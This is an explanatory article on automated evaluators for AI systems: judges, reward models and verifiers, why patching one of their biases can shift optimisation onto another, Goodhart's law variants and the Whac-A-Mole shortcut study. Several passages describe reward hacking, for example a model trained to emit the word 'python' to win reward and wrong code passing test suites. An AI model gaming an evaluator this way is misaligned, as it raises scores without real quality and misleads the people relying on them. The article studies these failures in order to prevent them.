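# Whether Fixing a Known Failure in an Automated Evaluator Creates New Ones

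## Automated evaluators, their errors and the ways they are patched

An automated evaluator is a program or model that scores or compares an AI system's outputs without a human judging each one. Developers use evaluators to rank models on benchmarks, pick the best of several draft answers, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that shifts a model towards whatever scored well. Human graders are too slow and expensive for most of this work.

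When someone finds an error in an automated evaluator, the usual response is a patch, a change meant to remove that particular error. Programmers have long known that fixing a bug in one part of a program can break another. They call this a regression, and they rerun old tests after each change to catch it. A patched evaluator can regress too, but it has a problem that ordinary software rarely has, because another model may be training against its scores. That training will push the model towards any evaluator error that raises its score, including errors that no test covered.

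### Kinds of evaluator

The most flexible kind of automated evaluator is the judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. It usually reads a question and two responses and picks the better one. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave fifteen judges such pairs and told them to weigh six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore the order and length of the responses.

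A reward model is typically a language model that developers have modified to output a single number instead of text. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses in which one is labeled as preferred. For example, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2 to supply the reward when training a small Llama model in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

A verifier can decide whether a response is correct when the question has a definite answer. Rule-based verifiers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference using fixed rules, such as a string match or a numerical tolerance. Model-based verifiers use a language model to make the comparison. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which hand-written rules may treat as different answers but a language model can recognise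 as the same. For code, the verifier is usually a test suite, which runs the submitted program and checks its output. A sorting function, for example, passes if it sorts a dozen sample lists correctly.

### False positives and false negatives

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers for mathematics and found that more than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but that on average they recognised only 86% of the correct answers. The other 14% were false negatives, mostly answers in an unexpected format.

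Other evaluators tend to make the opposite error, accepting work they should reject. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. It also describes an automated attacker that found wrong code that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The survey concludes that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

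Reward models and judges that compare answers err by ranking answers wrongly, rather than by wrongly accepting or rejecting them. The cause is often a spurious feature, a property such as length that changes the score without itself adding quality. Some of these errors have become less common. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts of the 2026 language-model judges beyond what chance would change, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Tone still causes errors. The same tests covered typed decision models, a cheap kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical one from 99% to 42%.

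### Measuring outputs and optimising for the score

Some evaluators only measure finished outputs, which don't change in response to the score. An error then shifts the average score by roughly how often it occurs. For example, if a test suite wrongly passes one program in a hundred, the reported pass rate is about one percentage point too high.

In the other use, the score is a target. A developer may sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection), or may train the model to raise its scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate how much harsher selection is than measurement on an evaluator's errors. If all the answers a model might give to a prompt are ranked by score, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the answer that best-of-n selection returns has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows.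 The chance that this answer comes from the top fraction δ of scores is 1 − (1 − δ)^n. For the top 1% and n = 64, this is about 47%. So an evaluator whose mistakes all sit among its top 1% of scores looks nearly perfect on average, but almost half of the answers it selects at n = 64 come from the faulty region.

The damage depends on the kind of error. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same constant to every score does not harm selection, since the ranking stays the same. Random errors are also fairly mild in training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the reward on 40% of the questions left a model at 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model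 could produce the word in any response and training reinforced it. This is reward hacking, in which the evaluator's errors let the score rise without any improvement in true quality.

A judge's scores can rise more than quality does even without retraining or best-of-n sampling with a large n. Wahi describes a prompt edit that raised a judge's approval of a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, found a similar effect in document search when they used the same judge to reorder the results and to grade them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by the judge but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human assessors. The reordering also improved the results by human standards, but by much less than the judge's scores implied.

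On real pools of candidate answers, Gui and colleagues found that quality rarely fell as n grew, and the cases where it did fall were all in code generation.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he observed in writing about British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens. In each, a proxy (here the evaluator's score) stands in for a goal (the quality people want).

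- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for its noise. The top scorer among 64 answers probably owes part of its score to luck, so it is worse than the score suggests.
- Extremal: the proxy tracked the goal over the ordinary range and stops doing so at the extremes. A reward model learned from answers of 100 to 300 words, where the longer ones were fuller, and it gives its highest scores to rambling answers of 3,000 words.
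- Causal: an intervention on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. Careful answers often carry citations, so a developer instructs the model to cite something every time. Scores go up and the answers are no more careful than before.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the proxy. A company that knows which judge runs a leaderboard tunes its entry to that judge.

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises the scheme, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what Goodhart's original law was about. Some mathematics supports the second objection. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which excessive optimisation is merely useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law holds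 depends on the distribution of large gaps between the measure and the goal. Gui and colleagues reach a compatible result for best-of-n selection when the errors are independent of quality. A larger n never hurts if the errors are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, the selected answer ends up no better than a random one as n grows.

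Repairing an evaluator does not eliminate the regressional variant of Goodhart's law as long as the evaluator's scores differ at all from quality.

### The usual patches

The easiest patch is to change the text that a judge reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge not to let order influence it and to penalise unnecessary length. A more detailed rubric (a list of scoring criteria) is the same type of patch. Such patches change the instructions but not the underlying model, which may be why they don't always work. All eight typed decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' study kept their position bias even though every prompt told them to ignore the order.

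Swapping the answer order is a more reliable fix for position bias. The developer asks the judge to compare the answers twice, once in each order, and either averages the two results or records a tie when they disagree. This doubles the number of judge calls, but averaging removes the position bias because each answer appears once in each position. The same method can't correct for length bias, because changing an answer's length changes the answer itself.

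Another group of patches adjusts the score after the evaluator has produced it. A statistical correction uses a set of cases to estimate how much a feature such as length affects the score, then subtracts that effect. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists length normalisation among the standard fixes for judges. A penalty term is cruder because the developer picks its strength by hand. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted λ × (number of tokens)/100 from the reward, where a token is a word or part of one, and tried λ = 4 and λ = 8. Both patches leave the reward model itself unchanged, including any other preferences it has.

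Developers can retrain a judge or reward model on counterexamples by collecting the responses that fooled it, labelling them correctly and fine-tuning on them. This changes the model's parameters and so, potentially, its verdicts on all other responses. They can also replace the evaluator or add a second component to it. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a language model rechecks answers that the rules reject. On a fixed set of cases, it recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. Developers can also average several reward models, which reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

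Repairing a test suite means adding tests where incorrect programs pass and correcting or deleting tests where correct programs fail. These repairs can replace one kind of error with the other. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote new tests for the repair, and 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Patches also go out of date. The advice to penalise length assumes a judge that favours long answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats that preference as general. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found it in most of the models it tested, but Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise answers. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, all five of the 2026 language-model judges showed a bias against padding, marking down better answers that contained it. Telling such a judge to penalise length would presumably make this bias worse.

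Some remedies leave the evaluator unchanged and weaken the optimisation instead. Soft best-of-n selection picks an answer at random, favouring those with high scores, whereas ordinary best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring answer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the soft version raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% in one condition of a robot-control experiment. This is not a patch in the sense used here, because the evaluator still gives the same scores.

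### What a new failure after a patch can mean

Suppose a team patches a judge that favoured long answers, and a month later somebody notices that the judge favours overconfident ones. Four different sequences of events could explain this, so the observation alone does not show that the patch caused the second bias.

The patch may have caused the judge to reward overconfidence. Perhaps the new prompt asks for "direct" answers, and the judge now favors certainty where it was indifferent before. The patch may instead have enlarged an existing error, because a mild preference for confidence counts for more once length is removed from the score. Or it may have exposed an error that another error was hiding. Overconfident answers tend to be short, so the old judge marked them down for being short and up for being confident, and the two errors cancelled out. Finally, the error may be unrelated to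 the patch. The judge may always have had this flaw without anyone checking for it, or something else may have changed in the same month. Dietz and colleagues list such changes as a standing hazard, since the language models behind judges can improve or degrade over time.

Two kinds of evidence distinguish these histories. One is a probe, in which the old and patched evaluators both score pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect feature. The other is a control run, which uses the old evaluator for the same selection or training.

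| History | Old evaluator on the probe | Patched evaluator on the probe | Control run with the old evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused | No error | Error | Failure absent |
| Enlarged | Smaller or rarer error | Larger or more frequent error | Failure present but weaker |
| Unmasked | Error | Same error | Failure absent or rare, because something else hid it |
| Unrelated | Same result as the patched evaluator | Same result as the old evaluator | Failure just as common |

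A probe has to isolate the feature it tests. A negative flip, meaning a case that the old evaluator judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly, does not prove that the patch caused the error, because the patch may have removed one of two errors that used to cancel. A single flip is also weak evidence when the judge is noisy. On one of Lukassen and colleagues' two datasets, the 2026 language-model judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when given an identical prompt again. The researchers therefore subtract that share before calling anything a bias, and a before-and-after comparison of a patched judge needs the same subtraction.

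Control runs test how a patch affects the optimised model, not the evaluator. Lamparth and colleagues trained models with and without the length penalty. Only the penalised models became overconfident and less accurate on factual questions, an outcome they call bias substitution, so the penalty was responsible and not training as such. But the underlying reward model was identical in every run. If its existing preference for confident prose drove the change, the penalty caused the failure in the trained model but only exposed an old error in the reward model, and these two problems call for different repairs.

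Wahi suggests a related measurement for an error that optimisation may have enlarged, which is the gap between score and true quality after optimisation minus the gap at the start. This requires a common scale for score and quality, and an independent estimate of quality, which is often hard to obtain.

The old evaluator may also be unavailable. A team that overwrites its old prompt has nothing to compare the new one with, and a judge that runs on a hosted model can be used only while the provider still serves that model.

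## Why removing one bias can move the problem elsewhere

When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, their models became overconfident. They also argue mathematically that a patch can work exactly as intended on a fixed set of cases and still have a side effect like this, for two reasons. Features of text tend to go together, so training that changes one also changes others. And developers usually check a patch on text that did not come from the model they are about to train.

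### How training responds to a score

Training on an evaluator's scores starts from a reference policy, which is the model as it stood beforehand. The aim is a high average score, minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The policy that does best on this combined objective has a known formula:

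π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy gives response y to prompt x, and R(x, y) is the evaluator's score. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one response scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1, but only about 1.1 when β = 10. A small β therefore means strong optimisation.

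The formula reweights whole responses. If long responses become more probable because they are long, then so does everything else that long responses tend to contain. This is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum of features and the features follow a joint normal distribution in the reference policy's outputs. Measure each feature in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The trained policy then has the same covariances as before, and its averages move by a simple amount:

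shift in the feature averages = (covariance matrix × weights) / β

This comes from multiplying the normal density by exp(R/β) and completing the square. A feature with no weight in the score still moves if it covaries with one that has weight.

### What a patch subtracts

Lamparth and colleagues measure an evaluator's dependence on a feature by linear regression. They take its scores on an audit set and fit them as a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder. The fitted weight on feature i, written g_i, is the evaluator's linear reliance on that feature. Their standard patch subtracts the corresponding term:

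patched score = original score − g_i × (feature i)

If a developer refits the regression on the same audit set after the patch, the weight on feature i is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. Checks that the patch removed the targeted bias and did not change the other weights therefore pass by construction. The length penalty in their training experiment has the same form as the patch, except that they chose its coefficient by hand.

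In this argument, a feature is "spurious" on an audit set if it makes no difference to the average true reward among responses that match on the prompt and all other features. Such a feature can still correlate with quality. For example, long answers may be better on average because good answers cover more ground, even though padding an answer doesn't improve it.

Reliance depends on both the evaluator and the audit set, because a regression on different responses can give different weights. Even when the weights are the same everywhere, the effect of training depends on how features covary in the reference policy's outputs, which may be quite different from how they covary in the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimisation gap.

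### A worked example with three features

Suppose an evaluator's score is 1 × length + 0.4 × confidence + 1 × quality. The true reward is quality alone, and β is 1. A developer notices the length bias and removes the length term, which leaves 0.4 × confidence + 1 × quality.

Two teams use this evaluator to train two different models. All three features have a variance of 1 in both.

- In the hedging model, longer answers contain more caveats. The covariance of length and confidence is −0.5, that of length and quality is 0.3, and that of confidence and quality is −0.3.
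- In the assertive model, longer answers sound surer of themselves. The covariance of length and confidence is +0.5, and the other two are zero.

For the hedging model under the original evaluator, the shifts are:

- length: 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.3 = 1.1
- confidence: 1 × (−0.5) + 0.4 + 1 × (−0.3) = −0.4
- quality: 1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.3) + 1 = 1.18

The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table. The untrained models have averages of zero throughout.

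| Trained model | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging model, original evaluator | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.18 |
| Hedging model, patched evaluator | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Assertive model, original evaluator | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Assertive model, patched evaluator | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

In both models, the patch reduces length by one standard deviation, as the developer wanted. In the hedging model, it also raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.3. In the assertive model, it lowers confidence by 0.5 and does not change quality.

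These two cases differ only in how each model writes, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the evaluator. Its weights go from (1, 0.4, 1) to (0, 0.4, 1) in both. Because the score is exactly linear in the features, a regression recovers those weights from any reasonably varied set of responses, including the trained models' own outputs.

In this example, the new failure comes from an old error that the patch unmasked, in the terms of the previous section. The evaluator's weight on confidence is 0.4 both before and after the patch. Before the patch, the reward for length lowered the hedging model's confidence by 0.5, which more than offset the evaluator's direct reward for confidence, and the patch removed that offset.

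Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as optimisation pressure redirected onto another feature, but the formula does not hold the total amount of pressure fixed. In the assertive model, both biases shrink. In both models, training with the patched evaluator leaves the policy closer to the reference policy than training with the original does.

### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a patch by comparing two policies, one optimised for the original score and one for the patched score, using the same β and reference policy. They check whether the average of any untargeted spurious feature has changed and whether true reward has changed.

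| Outcome | Other spurious features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation (R0) | No change | Rises |
| Contaminated success (R0cont) | At least one changes | Rises |
| Neutral bias substitution (R1) | At least one changes | No change |
| Harmful bias substitution (R1) | At least one changes | Falls |
| Overcorrection (R2) | No change | Falls |
| Silent non-op (R3) | No change | No change |

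In the linear example, removing a positive weight on length changes confidence only if length and confidence are correlated. It lowers quality if length and quality are positively correlated and raises quality if they are negatively correlated.

The hedging model is a case of harmful substitution. The assertive model counts as neutral substitution because the definition treats a change in either direction as redirection, though the label is odd for a patch that reduced two biases without a downside. A count of substitutions under this definition would therefore include some that a developer would welcome, so it matters which way each feature moved.

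A patch may overcorrect because it subtracts too much, in which case a smaller correction would have helped. It may also overcorrect because the feature it corrects for carried real information about quality, in which case even a partial patch would be no better than leaving the evaluator unchanged.

Another category, audit-distribution sensitivity (R4), applies when the same recipe for building a patch leads to different outcomes depending on which audit set the developer used to estimate the weight. An exactly linear score can't produce it, so Lamparth and colleagues add a squared term, making the score length + length² + confidence + quality. They set β to 4 and let length covary with confidence (0.3) and with quality (0.2). On an audit set of average-length responses, the estimated weight on length is 1.0, and subtracting it lowers quality by 0.10, a harmful substitution. On an audit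 set whose responses are on average 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the score mostly falls as length increases, so the estimated weight is −1.4. Subtracting this negative weight adds a bonus for length. Quality then rises by 0.14, but confidence rises too, which makes the result a contaminated success.

The predictions were checked by fitting reward models to 100,000 simulated preferences, 50 times for each of eight settings that together covered every category. The fitted models fell into the predicted category every time. This confirms the algebra, but it is not evidence about language models, because the simulated preferences followed the same assumptions as the theory.

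### What an audit set can and cannot settle

The main negative result is Theorem 3.9. For any β, there are four reference policies that share the same audit set, evaluator, patch, true reward and features, and for which every score computed on the audit set is identical. Yet training produces a successful mitigation with one, a contaminated success with another, a harmful substitution with a third and an overcorrection with the fourth. The identical scores include ranking accuracy, win rates, accuracy adjusted for style, and anything else a developer could calculate from the original scores, patched scores and features of the audit cases, even with the true reward of every case.

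The proof is a construction much like the worked example. The score is length + confidence + quality, and the patch removes the length term. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set. The four reference policies differ only in how length covaries with the other two features. The results below use β = 1.

| Length–confidence covariance | Length–quality covariance | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
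|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The covariances in the first two columns belong to the reference policies and can't be calculated from the audit set. Adding more audit cases, or more features per case, would not help as long as the cases don't come from those policies. In the harmful row, confidence falls, so this is again substitution only in the broad sense. Changing the length–confidence covariance in that row to −0.5 would make confidence rise instead, and the proof would still hold.

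Theorem 3.10, the positive counterpart, shows that a simple rule always returns the right outcome if the developer also has a list of the spurious features and outputs from both trained policies, the one optimised for the original score and the one optimised for the patched score. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by averages over those outputs. For each untargeted spurious feature and for true reward, the developer calculates the difference between the two policies' averages, then looks up the results in the table of outcomes, whose rows do not overlap. With finite samples, the rule treats a difference as zero if it falls within a margin of error.

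So Theorem 3.10 comes close to restating the definitions, but it is useful because it identifies a sufficient set of measurements. One of these, the true reward of newly generated outputs, is hard to get, and the theorem requires it. Theorem 3.9 assumes the true reward is known for the audit cases and shows that this information does not help there.

Lamparth and colleagues point out an exception to the negative result. All four reference policies in the proof differ from the audit set. If the audit set instead consists of the reference policy's own outputs and β is known, a developer can estimate the averages of both trained policies without training either one. The developer weights each audit response by exp(R/β), first using the original score and then the patched one. This works poorly when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. For the hedging model with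 the original evaluator and β = 1, the weighted audit set is about as informative as an unweighted one 12% of its size. At β = 0.5 that falls to 0.02%, so 10,000 weighted responses are about as informative as two unweighted ones.

Measures based only on rankings, such as ranking accuracy, also can't detect changes in the spread of an evaluator's scores. Patches usually cause such changes, and they can affect training. For example, halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.

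### Direction and strength

In the worked example, the patch reduces the standard deviation of the score across the untrained hedging model's outputs from 1.46 to 0.96, so the patched evaluator pushes the model less hard at the same β. But the patched score is a better guide to quality, since its correlation with quality on those outputs rises from 0.81 to 0.92.

Lamparth and colleagues separate the two effects with a version of the patch that scales the patched score back up to its original spread. In the hedging model, this version brings average quality to 1.34, compared with 1.18 under the original evaluator, and confidence ends at 0.15. The outcome changes from a harmful substitution to a contaminated success. The developer could get the same result by lowering β from 1 to about 0.66, so the loss of quality in the example came from weaker optimisation.

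Rescaling does not always recover the quality lost to the patch. Suppose the evaluator's weight on confidence is 1 instead of 0.4 and the rest of the hedging model is unchanged. The patch then lowers quality from 1.00 to 0.70, and rescaling the scores to their original spread raises it only to 0.84. The patched evaluator is still worse than the original because the patch removed the reward for length, which had been offsetting the strong reward for confidence.

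Comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, as well as at the same β, can distinguish serious substitution from a patch that merely weakened training. In the real length-penalty run, factual accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. Weaker optimisation alone would not cause this, because a model that barely trained would stay near its starting accuracy.

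### How far the argument reaches

Theorem 3.9 shows that audit scores are compatible with every outcome from success to overcorrection, but not how often each one occurs. If scores are exactly linear and features are normally distributed, how often quality falls depends on how often a penalised feature goes along with quality in the outputs of the model being trained. For length this seems quite likely, at least for models whose longer answers are fuller. Something like flattery could easily go along with lower quality, and removing the bias would then tend to raise quality. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published mitigation papers and found that none reported the measurements needed to certify a success, so the rate can't be estimated from the literature either.

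In the same linear setting, a clean success requires the targeted feature to be exactly uncorrelated with every other spurious feature. Real features are never exactly uncorrelated, so almost every effective patch will shift another bias slightly. The number of patches that count as clean depends on the margin of error, and a team with more data will detect more of these shifts.

The mechanism needs correlated features, and there is some direct evidence that models produce them. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. By the logic of the worked example, penalizing length should make a model more sycophantic. In their length-penalty run, they found no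 significant change in sycophancy, but there they measured it by whether a model changes its answer when a user pushes back. A correlation can suggest where a side effect might appear, but it isn't enough to predict one.

The mechanism also works only when a model is optimised against the evaluator. All the shifts in the example are proportional to 1/β, so with β = 10 the patch would raise the hedging model's confidence by 0.05 instead of 0.5. A team that only uses an evaluator to grade finished outputs has no reason from this argument to expect substitution, although a patch can still introduce ordinary grading errors. The formula for the trained policy describes the end point of ideal training, and real runs stop short of it. The normal distributions matter less because they only make the averages easy to calculate, and the gap between the audit set and the policy's outputs does not depend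 on them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method that trains a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The argument partly extends to such methods because a model trained this way is already the optimal policy for an implicit reward, β × log(π/π_ref). The rule in Theorem 3.10 applies unchanged because it depends only on the policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 3.9 for patches that edit the implicit reward. They expect the same conclusion for patches that change the training objective, as most published length corrections for DPO do, but they do not prove it.

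The certificate covers only the features someone thought to list, which is perhaps its most important limit. If nobody lists confidence, the rule labels the hedging model an overcorrection. A developer would then look for a smaller length correction when the actual problem is the reward for confidence. Likewise, a contaminated success looks clean when the contaminating feature is missing from the list. Subtracting several features at once leaves fewer features through which a bias could go unnoticed, but it doesn't eliminate them all.

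This matters most when the developer has no good independent measure of true quality, because the listed features are then the only warning and a change in an unlisted feature would go unnoticed. A good measure would show the fall from 1.18 to 0.88 whatever the list contains, and the list would only help to explain it. The rule also compares only averages, so it would miss a model that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones.

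### Earlier results on fixed proxies

Most earlier theory dealt with a model optimising one imperfect proxy that never changes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen it leaves out is worth no more than either room it includes. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Deleting the bedroom term would therefore make an unhackable proxy hackable.

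Their Theorem 1 shows that if the available policies include a continuous range in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks every policy equally. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. When the linear functions for the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

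With a finite set of policies, however, Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues guarantees an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem, which as first stated fails if the policies' visit counts (the frequencies just described) all lie on one line. A reward can only rank policies on a line in one direction, in the reverse direction, or all equal, so any unhackable proxy must be constant or equivalent to the true reward.

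These results are too coarse for judging whether a patch helps. The evaluator in the three-feature example is hackable both before and after the patch, and the same would be true with nearly any patch that left the evaluator imperfect. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more forgivingly. They start from a proxy that correlates with true reward in the reference policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its repaired proxy rules out such hacking. The guarantee is valuable, but the hedging model would satisfy it, because its quality after the patch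 is 0.88, well above the untrained model's zero. The loss shows up only in comparison with the 1.18 achieved with the unpatched evaluator. Lamparth and colleagues' main addition is to judge a patch this way, against the policy that the developer would otherwise have had.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, come closest to the problem with audit sets. They study reward models that have low error on their data but still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best achievable true reward. They trace this mainly to the shift in behaviour that optimisation causes. A low enough test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but no fixed level of error is safe for all data distributions. They also show that similar problems persist when the policy is penalised for moving away from a reference policy, as in RLHF.

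Their result also applies to a patched reward model, so a patch that reduces test error may not reduce regret. Theorem 3.9 is stronger in that it covers every possible audit score and not just average error, but it has no counterpart to their guarantee for very small errors. That guarantee is a reason to think repeated patching could eventually work if it kept reducing the error everywhere that mattered.

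Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study both fixed and changing proxies. In their model, a person cares about several attributes, a robot's proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. For example, the designers of a recommender system might value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement. True utility rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from the attributes that the proxy omits. They prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Under fairly general conditions, true utility can fall without limit.

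The results are more hopeful when the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals. Suppose each revision rewards the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and the robot never sacrifices an omitted attribute without some gain for the proxy. Then true utility rises as long as the robot moves only a short way between revisions. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant, a slightly different sequence of revisions leads to the best possible outcome. But if the robot might sacrifice omitted attributes without any gain for the proxy, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

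So editing a proxy can remove the problem instead of moving it, but the conditions are demanding. The person in the model sees the state the robot has produced, knows how much each attribute matters in that state, and revises the proxy before the robot has gone far. A developer who finds a length bias on an audit set, subtracts it, and then runs training to the end meets none of these conditions.

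## Patched judges and classifiers tested on fixed cases

The most direct way to look for a patch's side effects is to run the old and patched evaluators on the same cases and compare their errors. This can reveal whether the patch changed how the evaluator treats features that the patch did not target, but it can't reveal bias substitution, because no model trains against the scores. Experiments on image classifiers and language-model judges have found such changes, some large. Other patches appear almost free of side effects, but the researchers who report this mostly measured only the biases they set out to fix.

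### Classifiers that swap one cue for another

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), which studied shortcuts in image classifiers. A shortcut is a cue that a classifier uses because it happens to go along with the right answer in the training data. Each image in the paper's dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. The classifier must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The dataset contains exactly two shortcuts, the background and the other object.

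In the training images, the background matches the car 95% of the time, for example an alley behind a sedan or a forest road behind a truck. The object, such as a stop sign or a cow, also matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the background. Both cues therefore match the car in about 90% of the images, and neither does in 0.25%. In the test images, each cue matches the car half the time, so neither helps identify it.

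With ordinary training, the classifier scored 97.6% on images with the same mix of cues as the training data. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points when only the object was, and 69.2 points when both were. Li and colleagues then tried four published methods for making a classifier ignore a cue. All four need training images labeled for that cue, and such methods generally use the labels to reweight or resample the images. The table gives the results for the two methods with the largest effects, DI and SUBG. A negative number means accuracy rose.

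| Method | Labelled cue | Points lost, background misleads | Points lost, object misleads | Points lost, both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| DI | Background | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| DI | Object | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| DI | Both | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| SUBG | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| SUBG | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| SUBG | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

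Whenever a method had labels for only one cue, the classifier relied more on the other, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Li and colleagues leave the theory to future work, but the likely reason is that once the background stops predicting the answer, the object still predicts it 95% of the time and is probably easier to learn than the shape of a car. Retraining changed the classifier's own weights, whereas in the previous section's three-feature example the evaluator's other weights stayed fixed and only the trained policy changed.

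The last column of the table shows that when both cues mislead, every classifier patched for one cue does better than the unpatched one, and the DI classifier does much better. This complicates the Whac-A-Mole picture, because patching made the classifier worse on some images and better on others. Whether the patch helps overall depends on which images the classifier will be used on.

Using labels for both cues removed most of both problems but lowered accuracy on images like the training data, to 89.0% with DI and 71.1% with SUBG. The low SUBG figure is unsurprising because that method discards images until every combination of car and cues is equally common, which leaves about 1% of this dataset.

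Small changes in how a fix is applied can determine which cue a model relies on more. EIIL, a method that works without cue labels, uses a briefly trained network to guess where a shortcut is at work. When that network had made one pass through the training data, EIIL cut the accuracy loss from misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points but raised the loss from misleading objects to 24.7. After two passes, the loss was 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to an ordinary network relying mostly on the background in its first pass and more on the object in its second.

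The paper's own method did not have this problem. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and adds a component that predicts which layers suit a new image. Accuracy stayed at 96.7%, and the three losses were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But the method requires a developer to know in advance which cues are misleading, and a developer who knew that would not be fixing them one at a time.

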